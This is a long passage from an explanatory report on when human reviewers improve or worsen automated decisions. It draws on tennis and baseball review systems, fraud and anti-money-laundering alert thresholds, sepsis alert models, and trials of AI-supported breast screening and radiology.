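Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *w* the wrongful-override rate, the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects. Without a reviewer, the share of wrong final decisions is *e*. With one, the wrong decisions are the bad proposals that the reviewer accepts plus the good ones that the reviewer rejects:

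*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*).

This is less than *e* only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

The left side is the share of decisions in which the reviewer corrects a wrong proposal, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer replaces a correct proposal with a wrong one. So, when there are only two possible decisions, a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of their overrides are correct. The table applies the rule to 10,000 proposals and a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones.

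| AI error rate (*e*) | Wrongful-override rate (*w*) | Errors without reviewer | Rescued | Spoiled | Errors with reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 5% | 4% | 500 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 50 | 30 | 199 | 219 |

The reviewer in the first row reduces errors. The reviewer in the second row catches just as many wrong proposals but increases errors overall, because there are 19 correct proposals for every wrong one and rejecting even a small share of them can add more errors than the reviewer removes. The third row pairs the first row's reviewer with a better AI, and the reviewer now more than quadruples the number of errors. To reduce errors when the AI's error rate is 0.5%, this reviewer would have to wrongly override less than about 0.3% of correct proposals, or 30 in 9,950.

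An arrangement that worked when a company bought its software can therefore stop working after an upgrade without anyone noticing. The company would need to estimate *c* and *w* again, which it can do with seeded cases. The reviewer's behavior might also change after the upgrade, for example by overriding less often once mistakes become rare. That would reduce wrongful overrides, but probably catches too.

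A company can sometimes make the arrangement work by sending the reviewer fewer cases. Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors in the third row fall among 500 proposals that the software marks as uncertain, an error rate of 8%. If the reviewer sees only those 500, the reviewer corrects 24 errors and introduces about 9, so the total falls from 50 to about 35.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose every proposal is to release a payment, and the bank loses £1,000 when it releases a fraudulent payment and £20 when it stops a good one. The reviewer in the second row, who raised the number of errors, would save the bank £300,000 and cost it £7,600, before wages. The general condition multiplies each side of the rule by the cost of the error concerned.

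When there are more than two possible decisions, a reviewer may also replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, so *c* should include only the rejections that lead to the right answer. The rule can't be applied to judgements such as Balogun's red card, because nobody can agree on *e*.

### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and the results were more favourable when they created something, such as a text.

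Two of the experiments show why the average can be misleading. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time. The AI was equally accurate in both, so the difference must lie in the people and the task. The people classifying birds presumably knew things that the AI didn't, while those judging hotel reviews had little to add and sometimes rejected a correct answer. Across the meta-analysis, combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

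The experiments tested older AI systems. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so some tasks have probably moved from the group with the bird task to the group with the hotel review task. An organisation can't rely on the old averages to tell which group its own task is in.

Later studies help explain why reviewers misuse advice, and *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Caplin and colleagues (2026) found that mistaken beliefs can make people rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people may not adjust enough when their own information becomes more or less valuable. A radiologist who behaved like this would give the software much the same weight whether or not the ward had phoned. Albright (2026) found that a recommendation for leniency affected bail judges even when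 the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if the recommendation had supported it. So *c* and *w* can depend on who will take the blame, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

### When the person decides first

A person can make the first decision and a machine can check it on request, as officials and machines have done in tennis and baseball.

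| Order | Example | Who normally has the last word | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI proposes, person decides | Offside alerts | The person | Wrong proposals that the person accepts, and cases that trigger no alert |
| Person decides, machine checks on request | Tennis from 2006, baseball in 2026 | The machine, if someone asks | Mistakes that nobody challenges |
| Machine decides, person stands by | Line calls at Wimbledon in 2025 | The machine | Failures that nobody notices or acts on |

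The middle arrangement prevents one form of automation bias, because officials can't copy an answer they haven't seen. But knowing that a machine may contradict them in front of a crowd affects their decisions.

In March 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line judges' calls of in or out. Challenged calls were checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye confirmed the call. Hawk-Eye had recorded matches at some tournaments before challenges began, so Almog and colleagues could compare officials' original calls in 109 matches without the threat of review and 589 matches with it.

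Before review was available, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. With review, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line fell by 4.1 points. Officials probably preferred the mistake that was less awkward to correct. When an "out" call is reversed, the umpire may have to decide whether to replay the point, which may start a second argument.

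The evidence for this shift is good but not conclusive. The fall in mistaken "out" calls is not statistically significant by itself, though the overall shift across the line is (p = 0.034). In a comparison limited to tournaments observed both before and after the change, the shift was smaller and no longer significant. However, officials also adjusted within matches. After a public reversal, their next close calls moved away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

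Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes. On calls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was slightly but not significantly lower with review. Officials made about 12.5 mistakes per 100 of these calls, and challenges corrected only about 3.5 of them.

Major League Baseball used a similar system throughout the 2026 season. Each team started a game with two challenges and kept a challenge if it succeeded. Players made 10,557 challenges (4.35 a game), and 5,686 (54%) succeeded, KSL reported. Teams saved challenges for later, when a call might matter more. They succeeded 61% of the time in the first three innings but 40% in the ninth, when they took more chances because an unused challenge would soon be useless. The *ABS Metrics Documentation* on MLB's Baseball Savant site treats even a correct call as reasonable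 to challenge if the pitch was within three inches of the edge and at least 0.3 runs were at stake.

As in tennis, players let many wrong calls stand. Lee and colleagues looked at wrong calls on pitches one to three inches from the edge of the strike zone, when the team still had a challenge. Batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of them, and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players' challenges matched what they could see at the time more closely than the exact position of the pitch.

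Umpires also changed how they called pitches. Lee and colleagues compared data up to 24 August 2026 with the trend of the previous 11 seasons. The edge of the umpires' strike zone moved closer to the automated zone than the trend predicted, mainly because they called fewer strikes on pitches outside the automated zone. Their calls near the edge were no more consistent than the trend predicted. Dave Roberts, the manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, told an interviewer that umpires now "bear down" because nobody wants to be embarrassed. If they were only concentrating harder, one would expect more consistent calls near the edge, but the main change was in the edge's position.

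Even that result is hard to interpret, because MLB changed the definition of the zone in the same year and every umpire started using the new system at once. The share of fastballs near the edge that umpires called wrongly fell from 27.1% to 19.9%, but the first figure judges calls from earlier seasons by the 2026 zone, which umpires weren't trying to apply at the time. The effect of being corrected by the system also seems to fade quickly. After the system overturned a call for making the zone too small, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game, but the researchers could no longer detect the change at the start of their next game.

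Both sports show that an organisation can't work out the value of a checking machine from its employees' past mistakes alone, because the employees will start making different ones. Almog and colleagues calculated that the officials' response to Hawk-Eye justifies spending 32% more on it if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and cost nothing to correct. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out" call, the response makes the system worth less than past mistakes alone would suggest. A hospital that used software to check doctors' diagnoses could face the same problem. If the software embarrassed doctors by flagging missed cancers but didn't flag unnecessary biopsies, they might order more biopsies.

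Challenges also depend on someone to make them. A batter sees the pitch, cares about the call and loses something by challenging foolishly. A patient doesn't know that a radiologist has misread a scan, and a rejected job applicant rarely sees the shortlist. In these settings an organisation would have to choose which cases to check.

### When the machine decides and a person stands by

A machine that can correct a call could also make it. Lee and colleagues note that the Korean baseball league has used machines to call every ball and strike since 2024. MLB chose challenges instead, and a survey it conducted in 2024 suggests that fans agreed. *Inside Baseball* reports that 47% preferred challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation. Fans evidently want more than accuracy. Challenges keep some of the game's traditional skills useful, such as a catcher's ability to receive a borderline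 pitch so that it looks like a strike.

Automation also removes the option of saying that the evidence is unclear. When MLB officials use video to review other decisions, such as whether a runner was safe, they can let a call stand for lack of clear evidence, as they did in 367 of 1,294 team challenges in 2026. The automated zone can only call a ball or a strike. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said that umpires dislike being overturned by less than a tenth of an inch (about 2.5 millimetres). Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 millimetres in tennis. If its baseball system is no more precise, some of the closest reversals could be wrong.

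Tennis has largely moved to automatic line calling. Wimbledon replaced its line judges in 2025, following the Australian Open and the US Open, and kept about 80 of them as assistants to the umpires. In the fourth round that year, Sonay Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed beyond the baseline when her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, was one point from a 5–4 lead. The system made no call because someone had switched off the tracking by mistake. *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reports that the tracking was off for three points, though the club first said it was off for a whole game.

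The umpire, Nico Helwerth, had the authority to call the ball out himself, but he ordered a replay. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he thought the ball was out. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said that he had made his own rulings on the previous two points and that she assumed he hadn't seen this one properly. Two other officials should have told him that the tracking was off but didn't.

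*Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder* (eNCA, 2025) reported that Wimbledon then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually and said that the error "cannot now be repeated". This removes one cause, but a failed camera or a lost connection could still leave an umpire waiting for a call that never comes.

Something similar had happened in football on 17 June 2020, when Aston Villa played Sheffield United in the Premier League. Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught a free kick and carried the ball over his own goal line. The goal-line system should have signalled the referee's watch, but players and the goalpost had blocked the view of its seven cameras. The referee, Michael Oliver, received no signal and let play continue. Hawk-Eye, which ran the system, apologised and said that this had not happened before in more than 9,000 matches. The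 VAR could have checked the footage but didn't intervene. The referees' organisation said this was partly because the officials on the pitch had received no signal. The match finished 0–0, and Villa later avoided relegation by one point.

With so few errors to catch, a person reviewing every line call would probably fail the break-even test. But these cases show that a person kept on for emergencies needs to know when there is one. At both grounds, the absence of a signal could mean either that the machine had found nothing or that it wasn't working. A light that stayed on whenever tracking was active would have alerted Helwerth at Wimbledon when it went out. It wouldn't have helped at Villa Park, where the system was running but couldn't locate the ball. There, the VAR needed a separate "no reading" signal and an instruction to check the video whenever it appeared.

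## Setting the alert threshold to fit the reviewers' time

A detector with a lower alert threshold finds more of the real cases but also flags more harmless ones, so reviewers have less time for each alert. The threshold that looks best when engineers test the detector alone can therefore be a bad choice once people have to review the alerts.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At threshold A, its software flags 90% of the frauds and 2% of the honest transactions. Because 999,000 transactions are honest, this produces 19,980 false alerts and 900 true ones. Only 4.3% of the 20,880 alerts are real frauds.

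As with the brain scans in the first section, most alerts are false because real cases are rare. For half of the alerts to be real, the software would have to flag only about one in 1,110 honest transactions while still catching 90% of the fraudulent ones.

At the stricter threshold B, the software flags 70% of the frauds and 0.2% of the honest transactions. That makes 2,698 alerts, 700 true and 1,998 false, and precision rises to 25.9%. The bank misses 200 more frauds but has 18,182 fewer alerts to review.

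Now suppose the bank has 450 reviewer hours a month, and a proper review takes 5 minutes. Threshold A would need 1,740 hours, so reviewers would have only 1.3 minutes per alert. Threshold B would need about 225 hours, so they could spend the full 5 minutes on each alert and use only half their hours. Assume reviewers recognise 95% of the frauds they see when they have enough time, but only 60% when they have to hurry.

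| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds among the alerts | 900 | 700 |
| Honest transactions among the alerts | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 25.9% |
| Time per alert | 1.3 minutes | The full 5 minutes |
| Share of those frauds that reviewers recognise (assumed) | 60% | 95% |
| Frauds stopped | 540 | 665 |

The bank stops 125 more frauds with the setting that detects fewer of them. This result assumes that hurried reviewers recognise 60% of the frauds they review. If they recognised more than about 74%, threshold A would stop more frauds, so the bank should measure the effect of haste, for example with seeded cases. Threshold A would also be better if the bank hired enough reviewers to spend 5 minutes on every alert, since they would stop 855 frauds.

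### When a case is worth reviewing

The break-even rule in the previous section concerned whether a reviewer improves decisions overall. A similar calculation can help decide whether to send a particular case to a reviewer. If the payment goes through unless somebody stops it, a review is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*,

where

- *p* is the probability that the case is real,
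- *r* is the probability that the reviewer recognises a real case,
- *L* is the loss avoided by stopping a real case,
- *c* is the cost of the review,
- *f* is the probability that the reviewer wrongly stops a harmless case, and
- *F* is the cost of wrongly stopping it.

Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If the reviewer recognises 95% of frauds and each would cost the bank £500, a review saves £4.75 on average. If the review costs £3 in wages and the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of honest payments at a cost of £20 each, the average cost of a review is about £3.40, so the review is worthwhile. With these figures, the bank should review any payment with more than about a 0.7% chance of fraud.

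To choose a threshold, the bank should apply the rule to the extra alerts that a lower threshold would add. The average precision at threshold A is 4.3%, but of the 18,182 alerts added by moving from B to A, only 200 (1.1%) are frauds. Those alerts are still worth reviewing if the bank can hire more people at £3 a review. If it can't, reviewing one payment may leave no time for another that is more likely to be fraud, and *c* has to include that loss. Spending 5 minutes on a payment with a 1% chance of fraud instead of one with a 3% chance gives up £9.50 in expected savings.

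The rule also requires *p* to be a real probability, which a detector's score often isn't. A bank can treat a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of fraud only if about 1% of past transactions with that score were fraudulent. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much scores can vary between set-ups of the same model. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic, using eight set-ups. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of the answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. Changing only the prompt could therefore give an organisation's reviewers far more work, or almost none.

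### How people respond to false alarms

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on as normal when it is silent). Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond slowly or not at all, even to real emergencies (the "cry wolf" effect). When an alarm misses events, it mainly reduces reliance, and people start checking for themselves.

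Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a detector and a busy person as a single system. They showed that the best threshold for the detector alone is generally not the best for the two together, because extra alarms use up the person's attention. The bank's choice between A and B is an example.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 20 studies and estimated that people did worse with an automated aid than without one if its reliability was below about 70%. That figure doesn't translate into a minimum precision for a bank, because events in laboratory studies are usually much more common than fraud. At threshold A, the bank's software is right on 98% of all transactions, even though 96% of its alerts are false.

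An experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, also from 2007, suggests that false alarms can do wider damage than misses. Participants whose aid gave many false alarms became less willing to act on its alarms and also less willing to rely on it when it stayed silent. When the aid missed events instead, participants became less willing only to rely on its silence.

The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they neglected the real ones. They often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the traffic on their own screens, which probably helps them tell which alerts to ignore, whereas a bank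 reviewer with 1.3 minutes has much less information to judge by.

Hospitals have had this problem, usually called alert fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where clinicians had disengaged from an earlier tool that gave too many false positives. The team chose the new tool's threshold to prevent this from happening again, and accepted a hit rate of 76% instead of the 80% it had aimed for.

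### A bank that capped its alerts

American banks must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering. Software raises alerts about possible cases, an investigator looks into them, and the bank files a suspicious activity report if the suspicion holds up. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a university white paper, estimates that 90% to 95% of these alerts are false positives. At one large community bank, about 7,000 alerts in 2018 led to 60 investigations and nine reports, or about one report for every 780 alerts. Napier AI, a software vendor, cites this example from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

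With figures like these, a bank has a good reason to cut the number of alerts. U.S. Bank received a large penalty for the way it did so. According to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It capped the alerts from the six of its 22 detection rules that generated the most. The caps allowed it to employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

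The bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions because, from 2007, its staff reviewed samples of cases just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

The cases that U.S. Bank was ignoring were several hundred times more likely to end in a report than the alerts that the community bank in GAO's example was working through, although banks may differ in how readily they file reports. U.S. Bank could not have learned from a general false-positive figure whether its own threshold was too high.

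After an account generated an alert, the software also suppressed new ones from it for 90 days, however suspicious the activity. In June 2013 a review of wire transfers found that the software had flagged over 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them. The bank later went back over part of the period and filed 1,528 reports, covering $318 million, that it had missed because alerts were suppressed. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for these and other violations, and later imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine.

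This case limits the advice to fit the threshold to the reviewers' time. The bank's supervisor had warned it several times against matching its monitoring to the size of its staff. The invented bank could treat its 450 hours as fixed, but a bank with a legal duty to report has to start from the risk and then hire enough investigators. It can still choose a high threshold, provided it keeps testing cases below it and acts on the results.

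### Sepsis alerts that failed and sepsis alerts that helped

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that it had a hit rate of 33% and a precision of 12%. The model therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

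Many of the correct alerts probably told doctors little that they didn't already suspect. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. In the review rule, *L* is close to zero if the doctor is already treating the patient, however accurate the alert. The same article reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload.

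Workload can also change while the threshold stays the same. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* says that the pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

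Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The study compared the health systems at whatever threshold gave a hit rate of 60%.

| Health system | Score needed for a 60% hit rate | Share of visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Precision |
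| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The new version was better than the original at all four systems, but its precision varied between them. MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false-alarm rate but lower precision, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different hit rate, since the score needed ranged from 14 to 37.

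Even the 60% hit rate overstates how well the model performs. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have flagged only about 42% of the total in time.

Precision also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Counting alerts, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a precision of 14.5% per patient and about 4% per score at another threshold, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital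 needs the per-score figure to estimate its nurses' workload. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one can reduce the repeats, but Wong and colleagues found that precision stayed low.

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has better results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals, about one for every 15 visits. Its hit rate was 82%. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. After feedback from staff, the developers changed the version at one hospital to alert only after a sign of organ damage, which shortens the warning time but reduces false alarms.

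The 38% isn't directly comparable with Epic's 12%, because it relies on the judgement of clinicians who had seen the alert. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. However, response times weren't randomised, and clinicians may have responded faster on quiet shifts, when patients would have received better care anyway.

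A randomised trial in Thailand avoided that problem but measured a more modest outcome, whether sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% did in the group with alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management of sepsis*, found that automated alerts were associated with lower mortality. The association was weaker in intensive care, where alerts add less because staff already monitor patients closely.

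### How a Swedish trial sorted breast scans

Breast screening has a similar problem with rare events, since only about five or six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which scans need the second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and early results.

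The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. Radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

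| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The software labelled about 1% of scans extra-high-risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had followed the label, they would have recalled considerably more healthy women.

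Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

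The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can save a large part of its radiologists' time without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence for sorting by itself, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and the marks on the images. The designers wanted the scores to make radiologists more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones. This should help when the score is right, but when a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan, and that radiologist expects to find nothing. The AI group had fewer detected cases of invasive lobular cancer (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a scan, though the difference may be chance. The trial used one AI product and one make of scanner in a single country, so other programmes would need to check their own results.

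### Choosing between the remedies

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce the reviewers' workload. FIFA did something similar when it limited direct offside alerts to players more than 10 centimetres offside, and a company could raise the threshold at which its AI agents' actions need approval. However, FIFA left the closer offsides to the VAR. If nobody checks the cases below the threshold, raising it turns some correct alerts into missed cases that the organisation may never hear about.

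A ranked queue makes better use of the available time. Reviewers start with the highest scores and work down until they run out of time. In 450 hours, the invented bank's reviewers can check 5,400 transactions at 5 minutes per transaction. Suppose the 5,400 highest-scoring transactions contain 780 frauds, which is consistent with the figures for A and B.

| How the bank uses its 450 hours | Transactions reviewed | Frauds stopped |
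| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold A, every alert in a hurry | 20,880 | 540 |
| Threshold A, in order of arrival, 5 minutes each | 5,400 | 221 |
| Threshold B, 5 minutes each | 2,698 | 665 |
| Ranked queue, 5 minutes each | 5,400 | 741 |

The ranked queue does best because it uses the 225 hours that threshold B leaves idle. Working through A's alerts in order of arrival does worst because the reviewers treat a transaction that barely passed the threshold the same as one with a very high score. But a ranked queue works well only if cases can wait. A bank can't hold every payment until the end of the month to see which scores were highest, and a patient with sepsis can't wait at all. For urgent cases, an organisation can approximate a ranked queue by raising the threshold when reviewers are busy and lowering it when they are free, as long as it checks which cases it misses at busy times.

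Sorting by risk, as in MASAI, keeps some human attention on every case. The programme could do this because it already had two radiologists read each scan and could drop one reading. A bank with a million transactions a month would need nearly 17,000 hours to give each one even a minute. Screening programmes can also use AI to add a check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it. This protects against the radiologists' misses but still requires two readings of every scan.

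A bank has to check some of the transactions that nobody reviews to estimate how many frauds it misses among them, because none of these methods measures that. At threshold B, the 997,302 transactions without an alert include 300 frauds, or about one in 3,300. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no frauds about three times out of four. From a sample with no frauds, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that it was missing fewer than about 3,000, ten times the real number.

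Sampling just below the threshold is much more efficient. In the invented bank, the 2,702 transactions ranked just below threshold B contain 80 frauds. Reviewing 300 of them would take 25 hours and find about nine frauds, enough to show that the threshold is probably too high. U.S. Bank's tests worked this way. Such tests can't detect a new kind of fraud that the software scores very low, so a bank also needs some purely random checks, repeated every month so that the samples add up.

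How much an organisation should spend on these checks depends on what else would reveal its mistakes. A customer who loses money to a thief will usually complain, and a missed cancer will often show up within a few years. Nobody complains about laundered money, so a bank that stops sampling may have no other way to find the cases its threshold misses.

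## Showing the proposal so that the reviewer can judge it

After an organisation decides which cases go to a reviewer, it has to design the screen that shows the proposal. A designer can change when the reviewer sees the proposal, what it contains, whether it comes with an explanation, how much effort it takes to accept, and which answer is the default. Researchers have tested several of these choices by mixing wrong proposals with right ones and counting how many people accept the wrong ones.

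### How wrong suggestions affect radiologists

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast scans, with help from what they believed was an AI system. It suggested the right grade for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and the wrong grade for 12 of the other 40.

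| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

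The drops in a hospital may be larger or smaller than these. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated AI, not a working product. The figures compare the radiologists' grading after right suggestions with their grading after wrong ones, so they don't measure how the radiologists would have graded the same mammograms alone.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Where the AI raised a false alarm, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of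 30 readings both with and without it.

However, the inexperienced readers also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* similarly concludes from other studies that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and are most at risk from wrong ones.

A small simulation published this month found an even sharper divide. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which early-stage trainees chose the right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the share for advanced trainees barely changed, from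 90.7% to 89.3%.

Experience therefore seems to help, but not by a predictable amount. The wrong estimates in the trainee study differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so an advanced trainee had a good chance of noticing them. An expert can examine the spot that an aneurysm alert marks, but may find it much harder to confidently reject a mammogram grade that is off by one step. So an organisation can't assume that senior reviewers will make up for a badly designed screen.

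### Judging the case before seeing the proposal

One possible remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight had to record their answers before seeing it, and could then revise them.

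Those who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. For the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and for which the correct answer is therefore clearest, the results were:

| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reviewers who judged before seeing the AI's proposal were more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right. This AI was right on 94% of findings, so judging first had no net benefit. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI's proposal shown from the start and 90% with judging first, a difference too small to confirm in this experiment.

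The radiologists who judged first could still have benefited from the AI by revising their answers where its answer was better, but they rarely did. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this was because reopening a finished case takes effort and people dislike reversing themselves. If a bank has its officers judge each case before seeing the AI's proposal, they may stop using the AI.

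Recording a judgement first didn't take longer on average. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray, though times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a modest difference. However, the people who judged first rated the AI as less useful.

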